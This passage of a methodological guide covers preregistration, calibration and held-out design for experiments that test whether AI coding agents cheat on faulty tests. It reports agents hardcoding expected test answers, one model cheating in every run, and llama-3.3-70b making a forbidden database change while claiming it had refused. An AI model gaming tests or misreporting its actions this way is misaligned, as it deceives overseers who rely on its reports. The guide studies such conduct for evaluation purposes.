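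Pooling the batches is more lenient. If a prompt must have 4 to 16 successes in the first batch and 8 to 32 over all 40 runs, a strong first batch can make up for a weak second one. A prompt with a 30% success rate then passes 87% of the time, but the chance of accepting at least one of ten prompts with a 10% rate rises from 16% to 26%. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), a study of language models' reasoning, pools its attempts. It first required at least 3 successes in 4 attempts, which a process with a true success rate of 50% achieves 31% of the time. The study therefore made four more attempts in some cases and required at least 6 successes in 8, which the same process achieves 14% of the time. These extra attempts confirmed 13 of 16 candidates for one model and rejected the other model's only candidate.

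An evaluator who can't run a second batch can narrow the passing range instead. Suppose a prompt passes only if it produces 6 to 14 cheats in a single batch of 20. If ten prompts each have a true cheating rate of 10%, the chance of accepting at least one of them is only 11%. A prompt with a true rate of 50% still passes 96% of the time, but one with a true rate of 30% now passes only 58% of the time. The best rule depends on whether the evaluator would rather waste a confirmatory run on a weak prompt or reject a usable one.

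The calculation accounts only for random variation between runs. If agents cheat more on the 20 development tasks than on the confirmatory ones, both batches will overstate the baseline in the same way.

### Choosing the range from the effect and the budget

Limits such as 20% and 80% are often arbitrary. Vaccaro's example uses 20% and 90% without deriving either figure. An evaluator can instead calculate limits from the smallest effect worth detecting and the number of runs available, using the sample-size formula given earlier.

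Suppose the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a message that triples the odds of cheating or cuts them to a third. A baseline is acceptable if, by the formula, this requires no more runs than the evaluator has.

| Runs per condition | To detect an increase | To detect a decrease | To detect either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 12% to 71% | 29% to 88% | 29% to 71% |
| 120 | 8% to 80% | 20% to 92% | 20% to 80% |
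| 240 | 4% to 90% | 10% to 96% | 10% to 90% |

With 120 runs per condition, a range of 20% to 80% is right for an evaluator who wants to detect a change in either direction. The rule above uses this range because a teammate's message might discourage cheating as well as encourage it. With 84 runs the same range is too wide, and an evaluator interested only in an increase would reject usable prompts with rates between 12% and 20%.

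The calculation can also show that no baseline range is suitable. To detect a doubling of the odds, the evaluator needs about 130 runs per condition even at the most favourable baseline, so with 120 runs no prompt would be suitable. The evaluator then has to add runs or settle for detecting only larger effects, and it is better to learn this before calibration.

Baselines just above and below the limit differ little in practice. Detecting a fall in the odds to a third of their baseline value takes about 126 runs from a baseline of 19% and 114 from one of 21%. Twenty calibration runs can hardly distinguish the two, since a prompt at 19% passes one batch 54% of the time and a prompt at 21% passes 63% of the time. Fixing the limit in advance matters more than its exact value. A poorly chosen limit reduces power or rejects a usable prompt, but it doesn't create a false effect. Moving the limit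 later is more worrying if the evaluator has already seen results from both conditions.

A limit can also be impossible to meet. Zhu and Zhang required a judge's repeated rankings of the same candidate answers to correlate at 0.90 or more, but observed 0.40. For identical requests sent again the next day, they required agreement of 0.99 and observed 0.78. Both stages of their project ended at these checks, after almost 53,000 request attempts, without testing the hypothesis. More data would not have helped, since a simulated design with 748,000 calls met the criterion in none of 500 trials. Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot of about a thousand calls would have revealed both problems. They advise measuring the noise first, then calculating how often the rule would pass good and bad instruments, and freezing a threshold only after that.

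The evaluator can test the program that applies the rule without running a model, by feeding it invented results and checking that it accepts 4 of 20 and rejects 3. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) describes running the analysis program on simulated data with known answers before registration. Such tests find faults. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), the measuring code passed only four of six similar checks. Before any of the runs concerned, Qian discovered that one planned criterion was mathematically impossible to meet with the chosen way of combining agents' reports, and amended it. The invented data must stay out of the folder for real results. In an earlier attempt at their study, Salomon and colleagues had a test program whose made-up output matched the expected finding, and the analysis script would have read it as real data.

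### What a hash, a tag and a timestamp prove

The frozen record should contain the rule, the ten prompts, the task list, the scorer and the program that applies the rule. The University of Glasgow calls fixing a prompt in this way a *prompt lock*, and any later change in wording counts as a new version. In the coding example, a new version would have to pass both batches again, even if the change seemed trivial.

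A *cryptographic hash* is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different string. By publishing the hash, an evaluator can keep a prompt private until the study is over and still let readers who later receive the file check that it did not change. This works only if people cannot deliberately construct two files with the same hash. *Located but Not Releasable* used MD5, for which they can, so an author could in principle prepare two sets of criteria and reveal the more convenient one. Nobody has managed to construct two such files for SHA-256, the usual choice today.

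A hash lets readers check that a plan has not changed, but it doesn't show when the plan was written. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) gives the SHA-256 hash of its plan and a freeze time of 02:51 Hong Kong time on 1 October 2026, before any output from the main run existed. Readers have to take that time on trust. The paper also lists later departures from the plan, such as 287 requests instead of 300. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) likewise publishes its plan and hashes, with a freeze time from the author's own records. *From Plato to Aristotle* relies partly on file creation times to show that predictions came before scores, but anyone who controls the computer can alter those times.

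Many evaluators use git, a program that stores successive versions of files as *commits*. Each commit has a hash that covers its contents, its date and the previous commit, so nobody can change the date later without changing the hash. But git takes the date from the user's own computer, and the user can set it to any value when making the commit. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) is therefore only partly right to claim that committing a plan to git "fixes an immutable timestamp". The date becomes good evidence only once someone else holds a copy, for example a public hosting service that records when it received the commit.

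The same limit applies to a series of commits. Qian lists nine, including the plans, amendments and results, and states for each plan and amendment which runs had not yet happened. The links between commits prove their order but not that the plans came before the runs, because someone could do the experiment first and then create all nine commits in a suitable order. To check this, readers also need the host's record of when each commit arrived.

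A *version tag* is a readable name for a commit, such as "v1.0", that makes the frozen version easy to find. The owner can move the tag to another commit, so the evaluator should always give the commit's hash beside it. A *digital signature* shows that the holder of a particular key approved the contents. Salomon and colleagues required the lead researcher's signature at least 24 hours before the main run, though they acknowledge that outsiders cannot verify it from the released files alone.

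A *registry timestamp* is better evidence of when a plan existed, because an outside organisation stores the plan and sets the date. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* registered its plan on OSF, a public registry for research plans, before sending the models any formal requests. Access to the registration is restricted, so most readers cannot compare the plan with the paper. Registration also can't rule out that the evaluator had already run the experiment in private. Researchers using Vaccaro's template are therefore asked to attest that data collection has not begun, which discourages lying but doesn't prevent it.

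These records don't show that the runs used the frozen prompt, so the evaluator can also have the test program hash each prompt it sends and save the hash with the run. Salomon and colleagues did this for all 480 answers. They also had a program block the main run until the number of models matched the plan, the files matched their hashes, and no placeholders remained in the document. They added these checks because an earlier attempt had run six models instead of the planned two, under an unsigned plan. In the new study, the AI agent in charge of the runs didn't call any models until the document was signed. It then stopped again because one setting differed from the signed document.

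Freezing a prompt also freezes any mistakes in it. After the run, Salomon and colleagues found that the prompt for one of their 12 tasks contained notes revealing what the hidden tests checked. The notes appeared in every condition, so they didn't favour any biography, but all 40 runs of that task used the faulty prompt. Someone who did not write the prompts should therefore read each one in full, exactly as the model will receive it, before the evaluator freezes it.

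## How are development tasks kept apart from confirmatory tasks?

If the evaluator in the coding example reused the 20 development tasks in the confirmatory run, a large effect might mean only that the prompt suits those tasks. Before calibration starts, the evaluator therefore sets aside some tasks for the confirmatory run. How general a claim the result can support depends on how those tasks differ from the development tasks.

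### What can be held out

| Held out | In the coding example | What a confirmed effect supports |
|---|---|---|
| Runs (new random seeds) | The same problems, run again | The effect was not luck in the earlier runs |
| Tasks | New problems from the same collection | The effect holds for problems of this sort |
| Task families | Database problems, after development on text-processing problems | The effect holds beyond the sort of problem used in development |
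| Models | A model the evaluator never ran while adjusting the prompt | The effect is not peculiar to the models used for tuning |

A random seed is the number that determines a program's random choices, so a new seed amounts to a new run. Each kind of separation supports claims only about whatever was new. For example, running a new model on the old problems provides no evidence about new problems.

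*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) similarly proposes that the more general an agent's intended use, the more a benchmark's held-out set should differ from its training set. Most of the 17 agent benchmarks it analysed lacked a suitable held-out set, including seven that had none and no stated plan to add one. The paper focuses on developers who overfit agents to a benchmark, but an evaluator can overfit a prompt in the same way.

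*GRASP* (2026), which studies agents that write reusable skills for themselves, keeps some individual tasks and some whole task types out of development. On one medical benchmark, it holds out two of the ten task types completely, which can show whether a skill works on unfamiliar types. It divides each of the other eight into 12 development, 10 validation and 8 test tasks, so the test tasks can show whether a skill works on new cases of a familiar type.

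When there are only a few families, an evaluator can hold out each in turn. *RankCert* (Kadir, 2026) did this with five families of simulated learners to study when they provide enough evidence to choose one AI tutor over others. The selection methods could use four families, and the held-out family supplied the results for judging the choice. All five had passed the same check on how well they predicted real students' answers, but they were not interchangeable. In the domain with the least agreement, two families picked the same best tutor only 27% of the time on average.

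With five kinds of coding problem, the evaluator could likewise calibrate on four and test on the fifth, repeating this until each kind has been used for testing once. Each round might end with a different prompt, so the combined result would measure the calibration procedure more than any particular prompt.

### Why calibration runs cannot serve as the control group

Kadir used pilot runs only to check that the code worked, and reported no values from them as findings. Reusing calibration runs as the control group would save money, but it would bias the comparison because the evaluator chose the prompt based on those results.

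Suppose agents cheat 30% of the time under all ten candidate prompts, and the teammate's message has no effect. The evaluator expects an increase, so they run each prompt 20 times without the message and pick the one with the lowest rate, to leave the most room. If F(k) is the chance that a batch contains at most k runs with cheating, the lowest of the ten rates averages

(1/20) × Σ (1 − F(k))¹⁰, summed over k = 0 to 19,

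which is 15%. Fresh runs with the message will have a cheating rate of about 30%. An evaluator who compares them with the calibration runs will on average report a rise of 15 points that the message did not cause.

Larger batches shrink this error slowly. With 84 runs per prompt, the lowest of ten rates still averages about 22%. If the evaluator compares that batch with 84 fresh runs that include the message, the test will show a significant increase about 14% of the time, instead of 2.5%.

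Accepting the first prompt whose rate falls within a range reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Under the calibration rule for the coding example, a prompt that passes with a true cheating rate of 20% will show about 26% on average in its two batches. If those batches serve as the control group, a message with no effect will seem to reduce cheating by about 6 points.

Even without any selection, the calibration runs use different tasks and take place earlier than the confirmatory runs. So the evaluator should run a new control group on the confirmatory tasks, mixing its runs in random order with those that include the message.

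### How information leaks from one set to the other

Tasks with different names can be nearly identical. Suppose a collection contains three versions of one programming problem, each with a different faulty test. If one version is in the development set and another is in the confirmatory set, the evaluator has already seen how agents handle that problem. *CoEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models can improve agent systems, avoids this by keeping related material together. In one of its sources, tasks are variants of scenes, and all variants of a scene go into the same set. In another, tests of an agent's memory depend on earlier conversations, so each memory scenario stays with its conversations and records.

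Shared templates are harder to notice than variants. If a program generated all the problems from one template and changed only the names and numbers, a sentence in the prompt may work because it fits that template. The evaluator can put all the problems from one template into the same set, or keep the split and claim only that the effect holds for problems from that template. Counting the tasks that appear in both sets does not detect variants or shared templates, because each variant or templated problem counts as a different task.

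A prompt can leak confirmatory tasks if it includes worked examples. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) excluded a ready-made "few-shot" agent, one whose prompt contained examples, because data leakage had invalidated its results. An automated analysis of the agents' logs revealed the problem. In the coding example, the evaluator should check that no example in the prompt comes from a confirmatory problem or a variant of one.

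Repairing the scorer after seeing confirmatory output is a leak even when the repair is correct, because the repair can change a conclusion. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports that a documented, correct change to the scoring of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. If the fault is only in the scorer, someone who does not know which condition each transcript came from can write the correction. The evaluator can then rescore every stored transcript and publish the results from both versions of the scorer. If the fault affected what agents saw or could do, the evaluator needs new runs.

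Leakage through the evaluator's own memory is the hardest to prevent. Suppose the first confirmatory run finds no effect, and the evaluator revises the prompt, freezes it again and tests it on the same held-out problems. The evaluator now knows which problems agents cheat on and what they write when they do. After a few rounds, the held-out problems are effectively development tasks. *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (2026) notes that the worry about researchers fitting their designs to test sets is decades old, and considers it acute now that agents do research. The agents it studied also recognised most of the datasets from their documentation alone. Splitting a public dataset does not solve that problem, because the model may know both halves from training.

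If an AI agent rewrites the prompt, the evaluator can control what that agent sees. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system in which agents improve another agent's setup. These agents see only the training cases, and after each round the controlling program extracts only the overall pass rate from the held-out cases. This hides individual failures, but an evaluator who keeps whichever version scores highest on the held-out cases is still tuning on them.

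A held-out set also has to be large enough to show whether a gain generalises. In that system's largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. The paper describes this as its only result strong enough to support a claim of generalisation. But a gain of 10.5 points on 19 cases amounts to two cases, and one case more or fewer would have made it about 16 or 5 points. The other held-out sets had only four to eight cases, and the system skips the held-out set for collections of fewer than 20.

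### Holding out models: AgentRelBench

*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) held out models instead of tasks. It introduced AgentRelBench, a set of 20 customer-service and IT-support tasks in which agents change records in a database. A program compares the database before and after each run to find damage, meaning irreversible changes that the task did not allow. The main question was whether a model that does damage on a task does so on every run of that task, in which case one run would reveal it.

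Khurdi designed the study using four development models and tuned task difficulty on only two of them. Three held-out models had no contact with the test software before their final runs. They ran last, and Khurdi read the results once, after all three had finished. Under the frozen plan, any repair to the test software after a held-out model had run would void that model's held-out status, and that part of the study would restart with a fresh model. The rule is strict, but it removes the temptation to call a repair minor after seeing how it affects the result.

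The plan also counted a damage rate as clearly between never and always if its exact 95% interval lay entirely between 5% and 95%. This requires damage in 4 to 12 of 16 runs, or in 5 to 27 of 32. With 20 runs, the criterion would accept 4 to 16, which are the limits in the calibration rule for the coding example. A result of 4 in 20 therefore excludes true rates below about 6%, but it doesn't show that the true rate is 20%. Four combinations of a held-out model and a task met the criterion, and they involved two different models, the minimum that the plan required. No combination produced damage in every run.

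Tests on held-out models also corrected a finding that Khurdi had initially favoured. In 12 of 16 runs on a task with a forbidden change, llama-3.3-70b made the change but reported that it had refused. If agents in general did this, a judge reading only the transcripts would often miss the damage. But gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.2, the held-out models chosen to test the claim, did damage in 16 runs on the same task and reported a refusal in only one. Khurdi therefore dropped the general claim, following a criterion written in advance. Repeating the task with only the Llama model would probably have confirmed the pattern without revealing that the claim was too broad.

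Another statistic was the *miss rate*, the chance that a single run looks clean when the model sometimes does damage on that task. The plan required at least eight model-task pairs that produced damage among the held-out models, but there were only five. Their average miss rate was 57.5%, compared with 80% for 13 pairs among the development models. Khurdi reported the held-out figure as underpowered and did not count it as confirmation. Adding one or two weak models would probably have met the minimum, since weaker models do damage on more tasks and the smallest development model did so on seven. Khurdi declined to add them because this would follow the letter of the rule while gaming its intent.

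Khurdi kept two held-out pairs that had errors in more than 20% of their runs, although the plan called for a rerun. The paper discloses this and reports that leaving them out would raise the miss rate to 62.5%. The plan was also ambiguous about how to weight the pairs. The miss rate was supposed to exceed 50%, and it is 57.5% if all pairs count equally but 49.4% if pairs with more damage count for more.

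The shortage of pairs is a sign of how poorly calibration can carry over. Khurdi designed 16 of the 20 tasks to produce damage some of the time. Even on the development models, only 11 of the 64 pairs involving these tasks produced any damage in 8 runs each. On the held-out models, only 5 of 48 did, with at least as many runs per pair. Small pilots were also unreliable. On the task with the forbidden change, qwen3-32b did damage in 3 of 8 pilot runs but only 1 of 16 later ones, while llama-3.3-70b went from 3 of 8 to 12 of 16, so either pilot batch would have made a misleading control group.

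Every model worked on the same 20 tasks, so the study supports claims about new models on those tasks. It does not test whether the pattern holds on other tasks, and Khurdi notes that the pattern could differ on tasks drawn from real use.

### When calibration does not carry over

Confirmatory tasks that differ more from the development tasks can support a more general claim, but the calibrated baseline is less likely to hold on them. Some difference remains even when the evaluator splits one collection at random. If the true cheating rates of individual problems have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the difference between the average rates of two random sets of 20 problems will have a standard deviation of 9.5 points. A baseline of 30% on the development tasks could therefore easily become 20% or 40% on the confirmatory ones. Balancing the sets by a feature known in advance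 reduces this difference. *CoEvoBench*, for example, balances one of its sources by difficulty and another by the tasks' software project.

Filtering only one of the sets makes them differ more. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) trained a system to decide when an agent should consult a stronger model. For one benchmark, it removed the tasks that neither model ever solved from the development set but left them in the test set, where they made up 15 of the 50 tasks. The paper warns that the frozen system may consult the stronger model too often on the harder test set. Or suppose agents never cheat on 30% of coding problems, and the evaluator removes those problems from the development set only. A baseline cheating rate of 25% in development then becomes 17.5% in the confirmatory run, below an acceptance range of 20% to 80%.

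Calibration can fail even when the new cases are no harder. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* tests a small model that answers set questions about workflow records, such as whether to pay an invoice. A program accepts an answer if the model's confidence is above a threshold and would otherwise pass the question to a stronger judge. The study chose the threshold on 1,000 decisions, aiming for an error rate of at most 10% among accepted answers, and then froze it. This rate was 9.2% on those decisions but 14.0% on 1,000 new ones.

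A later, exploratory analysis in the same paper found that the problem came from using the same 1,000 decisions twice, not from the new cases. The study had first used these decisions to fit a flexible curve that adjusted the model's confidence. The curve pushed many of the errors it was fitted on below the threshold, so the accepted answers looked more accurate than they were. When the study ranked answers by the model's original confidence instead and accepted the same share in each set, 14.3% of accepted answers were wrong in the calibration set and 12.7% in the new one. An adjustment with only one parameter, which is harder to overfit, would have given 9.4% errors on the calibration set and 10.0% on the new one.

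Choosing the threshold more cautiously would also have helped. If the study had required the upper end of the error rate's confidence interval to be below 10%, it would have picked a stricter threshold, with an error rate of 10.1% on new cases. It would then have accepted 53% of answers instead of 67%. In the coding example, the evaluator should divide the development tasks again, using one part to write prompts and the other to check their baseline. Otherwise, the evaluator may write a prompt that suits 20 particular problems and then measure its baseline on those same problems.

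In a separate experiment in that paper, the model judged cases that really did differ, 120 claims about invented documents from the same four business areas. Its accuracy was 62%, compared with 86% on the benchmark's own yes-or-no questions. No threshold brought the error rate among accepted answers down to 10%, so fitting the original threshold better would not have solved the problem.

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) separated calibration from testing more strictly. It used records of 500 real groups discussing a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. A fixed hash of each group's identifier assigned 400 groups to calibration and 100 to the held-out set, so nobody could choose which group went where. The preregistration included hashes of both lists. Agents then replayed the discussions, each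 starting from one participant's original answer.

Calibration could tune only one target, the share of groups whose average accuracy improved through discussion. Among people in the 400 calibration groups, this was 35.8%. Shao could vary only the instructions about staying in role and the temperature, chose the setting whose simulated rate came closest to the target, and inspected no other outcome. The held-out groups gave these results:

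| Outcome | People | DeepSeek, chat mode | DeepSeek, reasoning mode | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group improved (tuned) | 41.0% | 60.7% | 85.3% | 37.7% |
| All members agreed at the end (not tuned) | 24.0% | 86.0% | 96.0% | 65.7% |

The two DeepSeek modes missed even the target used for tuning. The selection rule is a more likely explanation than unusual held-out groups, because it accepted the closest setting however far that was from the target. The difference between 35.8% and 41.0% among people is within ordinary sampling variation. On the held-out groups, all three versions of the instructions gave DeepSeek improvement rates of 59.7% or more. An acceptance range, such as within ten points of the human rate, could have stopped the study before the main run or required it to report the mismatch at that point.

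The simulations missed by far more on agreement, the outcome that was not tuned. Part of that gap comes from people who never posted, because the records keep their old answers. Among the 45 groups in which everyone spoke, 51.1% of human groups agreed, compared with 85.2% and 95.6% of the simulated ones. Shao reports choosing this comparison only after seeing the held-out results. Qwen, which Shao added as a further check on the same groups, came close to the human improvement rate but still produced far too much agreement. A prompt that passes calibration on one statistic may therefore be badly off on another. The evaluator should calibrate on the outcome that the confirmatory run will measure, using only the control condition.

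An evaluator who wants both a reliable baseline and a general claim can use two confirmatory sets. The main test uses the first set, a random sample from the same collection as the development tasks. The second set contains a new family of problems and is analysed separately to show whether the effect extends to them. The evaluator can also set aside a few extra problems from the new family and run the frozen prompt on them without the teammate's message. If agents almost never cheat on these extra problems, the evaluator knows before the test that finding no decrease in cheating in the second set would be weak evidence that a warning doesn't work there.

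## What should happen when no prompt meets the range?

Suppose the evaluator in the coding example tries all ten candidate prompts, and at most three of the 20 control agents cheat under each one. The calibration rule requires at least four, so no prompt passes. The rule then requires the evaluator to report the rates and not start the confirmatory run. Another rule might permit a different response. If the rule doesn't cover this case, the evaluator has to choose a response after seeing the rates.

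| Response | In the coding example | What the study can then claim |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Report the ten rates and don't test the message | How rarely agents cheat under these prompts |
| Drop a model or condition | Continue only with models whose baseline is in range | The message's effect on those models |
| Use a prepared fallback | Switch to a backup set of problems named in the frozen plan | The message's effect on the backup problems |
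| Amend and calibrate again | Write new prompts, date the change and calibrate on fresh development tasks | The original claim, if nobody has seen the effect and the new prompts still fit the question |
| Run anyway, as exploratory | Use the best available prompt | A hypothesis for a later test |
| Widen the range | Accept three cheats in 20 after seeing the counts | An effect, if one appears in new data, but little if none does |

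Stopping is the safest response, and Chen and colleagues' plan required it if their pilot failed. A stop rule can also apply to a claim instead of a run. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) examines agents that keep searching after judging the evidence useless. Its plan required the researchers to withdraw their claim about an intervention if their first hypothesis failed for two of three small models. That did not happen, but the rule would have prevented them from basing the claim on the one model where the hypothesis held.

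Dropping a condition makes sense when the pilot shows that it doesn't do what the evaluator intended. In *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), agents decided which measurements to order when results were noisy, and the researchers had registered a cap on repeat orders. In trial runs, agents responded to the cap by proposing new names, most of them non-viable, so the researchers withdrew it before the main run. They could no longer make any claim about caps, but their other comparisons did not depend on the capped condition.

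A fallback can be a method of analysis as well as a set of tasks. Ozer and colleagues knew from Ozer and Nti's earlier study that some models never cheat and others always do. Ordinary logistic regression fails on such data, so they registered a version that can handle it and did not have to choose a new analysis after seeing the results.

Researchers can also run the study and label it exploratory, as in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026). Its researchers had registered their hypotheses and thresholds but had not completed the freeze that their registration required. Even with the freeze, three repetitions per condition would have provided only weak evidence. The label has to apply to the conclusions too, because calling the run exploratory in an appendix does little good if the abstract states the effect as a finding.

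### Why widening the range defeats its purpose

Lowering the limit by one, from four cheats to three, can make the two-batch rule much less strict. If all ten prompts have a true cheating rate of 10%, the rule accepts at least one of them 16% of the time with a limit of four and 67% of the time with a limit of three. An evaluator who lowers the limit to three because the best prompt produced three cheats would probably have lowered it to two if the best prompt had produced two, so the range in effect has no lower limit.

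If the evaluator has seen only control runs, the main drawback of widening the range is that the confirmatory run may have too little room for a decrease. An evaluator who has seen both conditions may accept an out-of-range prompt under which the message seemed to work and reject one under which it didn't. This selects prompts based on the observed effect, and readers can't detect it if the write-up gives only the final range.

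Sometimes the limit was wrong. With 120 runs per condition, a baseline of 8% is high enough to detect a tripling of the odds, so a lower limit of 20% is too strict if the hypothesis concerns only an increase. The evaluator could have worked this out before calibration, because it depends on the design and not on the observed rates. But the evaluator probably looked for a mistake because the rates were disappointing, so they should amend the limit and apply it to new runs on fresh development tasks, not to the batches that have just failed.

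An amendment is easiest to defend if the reason for it would hold whatever the effect turned out to be, nobody has yet compared the conditions, and the change applies equally to all of them. It must also be made before the data it governs are collected. Qian, for example, amended the plan after one of the study's checks revealed faults in the protocol, and committed the amendment before rerunning the affected part. An amendment that drops a claim needs less justification than one that keeps the claim but relaxes its requirements.

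Researchers should also state in the amendment what they already knew. The frozen plan of *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), a study of a training method for agents, described a set of test tasks as "never used for any decision". An amendment qualified this phrase because the researchers had seen results on those tasks three times before the study, including during calibration. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* reports that one of its amendments came after a registered prediction had failed, so readers can treat the amendment as a response to the failure, even though it came before the runs it applied to.

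### A pilot with no events

Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, examined whether the language of a simulated customer affects how often customer-service agents "collapse". An agent collapses if it sends five or more consecutive replies of at most two tokens each without using a tool. Only one of four agents ever collapsed on retail tasks. Chen planned to add an agent from another vendor for a second experiment with airline tasks, but it did not collapse in any of its 120 pilot episodes. Zero collapses would fall short of any minimum, so Chen could drop the agent under a pre-registered stopping rule without making a judgement call.

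By then, Chen had seen the retail results and the pilot, but not the main airline results. Chen still lists the removal as a deviation because the design changed after pilot data came in. The remaining agent collapsed in 9.7% of airline episodes with an English-speaking customer and 4.3% with a Chinese-speaking one. On retail tasks, it collapsed less often in English (6.5%) than in Chinese (13.2%). Chen can therefore claim that the language effect on this agent depends on the domain, but describes whether other agents that collapse would show the same reversal as an open question.

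The failed pilot is itself a result. If an agent collapses with probability p in each independent episode, the chance of no collapse in 120 episodes is (1 − p)¹²⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/120) = 2.5%.

If the true rate were above 2.5%, the chance of seeing no collapses would therefore be less than 5%, so 2.5% is the upper 95% confidence bound. For zero events in n runs, this bound is approximately 3/n. It is one-sided, which suits a count of zero because no lower count is possible. The two-sided interval used earlier for 0 of 300 runs is slightly wider and would extend to 3.0% for 0 of 120.

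The pilot also shows that the two agents differ. The new agent completed 120 episodes without a collapse. If its collapse rate had been 4.3%, the lower of the first agent's two airline rates, the chance of that result would have been only 0.5%.

The bound holds for the tasks and the prompt in the pilot. Suppose no agent cheats in 120 control runs, six on each of 20 coding problems. The average cheating rate on those 20 problems is then below about 2.5%. The evidence may be much weaker for other problems of the same kind. In the extreme case, agents always cheat on some problems and never on others, so repeating a problem adds no information. Twenty problems without cheating would then show only that agents cheat on fewer than 14% of such problems.

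If agents never cheat at baseline, an evaluator can't test whether a warning reduces cheating, but can still test for a large increase. If no agents cheat without the teammate's message and 10% cheat with it, about 80 runs per condition give an 80% chance of detecting the difference with an exact test. Evaluators should therefore consider whether they are testing for an increase or a decrease before writing a rule that drops every model with a baseline of zero.

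### A failed criterion that was never checked again

*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) tested whether telling models to reason at length makes them worse at recognising questions that nobody can answer, such as some long-range political forecasts. The models only answered questions, so this was not an agent evaluation, but its pilot had the same role. Bogdan planned to identify unanswerable questions with a score based partly on how much a model's answers varied between repeated runs. The first pilot criterion required this score to be higher for eight unanswerable questions than for two controls, one in arithmetic and one in probability. If the pilot failed this criterion, Bogdan planned to revise the score and amend the preregistration.

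In 150 responses from one small model, Mistral-7B, the score averaged 0.37 for the unanswerable questions and 0.40 for the controls. Bogdan called this inconclusive, but the result failed the written criterion. Two questions caused the failure. On one unanswerable question, the model correctly answered "cannot be determined" all 15 times, so its answers did not vary. On the control question 47 × 83, it was right only once in 15 attempts and gave a variety of wrong answers. These are faults in the score, so revising it was reasonable.

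The amendment is harder to defend because Bogdan had already seen pilot results for short and long reasoning. The pilot included this comparison to check another criterion, that at least one of the eight questions show the predicted effect. On one question, the share of "cannot be determined" answers fell from 100% to zero when the prompt asked for any reasoning. On another, it rose from zero to 67%. The amended score would also have included how much the answers varied across the reasoning-length conditions, which is close to the effect under test. Questions that showed the effect would therefore have been more likely to count as unanswerable.

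The confirmatory run used neither version of the score. Part of the score required confidence ratings that the run did not collect, so Bogdan instead sorted the questions by the category they had been written for. The paper discloses this and argues that the questions had already passed other checks, such as whether several models disagreed about the answer. But nobody repeated the check that had failed in the pilot. At least one question, about the sum of two dice, appeared in both the pilot and the confirmatory run.

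Across seven models, correct answers to 31 unanswerable questions fell from 77% with a direct answer to about 64% with reasoning, while accuracy on 14 controls fell by less than two points. This effect was fairly clear for the models together, and in separate fits it was clear for three of them. The result for Mistral-7B, the pilot model, went slightly against the prediction.

This supports the claim that asking for more reasoning makes some models less likely to say that such questions have no answer. It is weaker evidence for Bogdan's explanation, that reasoning does harm when a model is unsure how far to trust its own evidence. Without the score that was supposed to measure that uncertainty, it remains possible that long reasoning simply tends to end in a definite answer, whatever the question. That tendency would produce the same pattern, because "Cannot be determined" was the correct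 answer to every unanswerable question and to none of the controls.

### Giving up the outcome instead of the range

Salomon and colleagues went ahead with an earlier run of their persona project even though calibration had shown tasks at the floor and the ceiling. For the new study, they wrote a series of checks, which they call gates. One blocked the main run if the baseline pass rate on any task was outside a set band.

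The gate did not solve the problem, because both models passed nearly all the tests on any fair task. Salomon and colleagues concluded that they could reach the band only by making the tasks artificially adversarial. Since pass rates of 92% and 97% were outside the band, they signed an amendment before the main run that removed correctness from the primary outcomes and kept it as a background measure. At that point they had seen the pilot's pass rates and the earlier studies in the project, but no data from the main run. They relied instead on other outcomes, such as the length of the code.

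In the main run, Claude Opus scored 92% on correctness without a persona, and GPT-5.5 scored 97%. No persona raised these scores, but the largest possible gains were only 8 and 3 points, respectively. The paper therefore reports no observed improvement, but does not conclude that personas cannot improve code.

The ceiling still left room to detect a decrease. Claude Opus's correctness fell from 92% to 67% when the prompt described it as a research librarian, the largest change in correctness in the study, and 12 of its 60 responses contained no code. Because of the amendment, this drop could not by itself confirm the hypothesis that personas affect the two models differently. With separate ranges for increases and decreases, correctness might have remained a primary outcome for decreases.

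The demotion also kept the study from relying on a fragile result. The difference between the models in how personas affected correctness was highly significant in the registered analysis, but not in a later analysis that allowed for the results clustering within only 12 tasks (p = 0.12). The difference in visible response length remained significant, although the researchers made that their main measure of length only after the run.

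### Repairing the delivery of a message

Ozer and colleagues registered their hypotheses before collecting any data, including pilot data. They describe their pilot as a software check and give no pass mark for it. In the first pilot, the notice about a new chat message reached 36 fast-working agents only after they had decided to submit, and none of them read the message. The researchers then attached the notice to a tool result that each agent had not yet seen. In a second pilot of 20 teams, the notice arrived before the agent's next decision.

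This change is easy to defend because it fixed a delivery fault that was clear from the logs, and it would have been needed whatever effect the message had on cheating. The notice worked the same way whether the message came from a cheating teammate or an honest one. The researchers also excluded all pilot teams from the analysis and listed the change in an appendix.

The repair worked for the two Claude models, which read the message in 96% and 92% of cases in the main run. It failed for GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the message in none of 120 cases. These agents submitted as soon as their tests passed, and 86% of all GPT-5.6 Sol agents had written the faulty test's expected answer into their code before they first ran the tests. The second pilot had checked when the notice arrived, but the experiment depended on whether agents read the message. A criterion such as "at least 80% of each model's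 agents open the chat" would probably have revealed the problem before the main run.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in every run, whatever the teammate did. It never read what its teammates wrote, so this is not evidence that it ignores honest ones. The study's claims about peer influence therefore apply only to the other six models.

### What happens when only models that vary are kept

Ozer and colleagues also kept models with cheating rates of 0% and 100%. In the three conditions, a scripted teammate stayed silent, said it had cheated, or said it had honestly reported the faulty test. The next table shows how the average result would have changed if the researchers had kept only some of the models.

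| Models included | Cheating with a silent teammate | Change with a cheating teammate | Change with an honest teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
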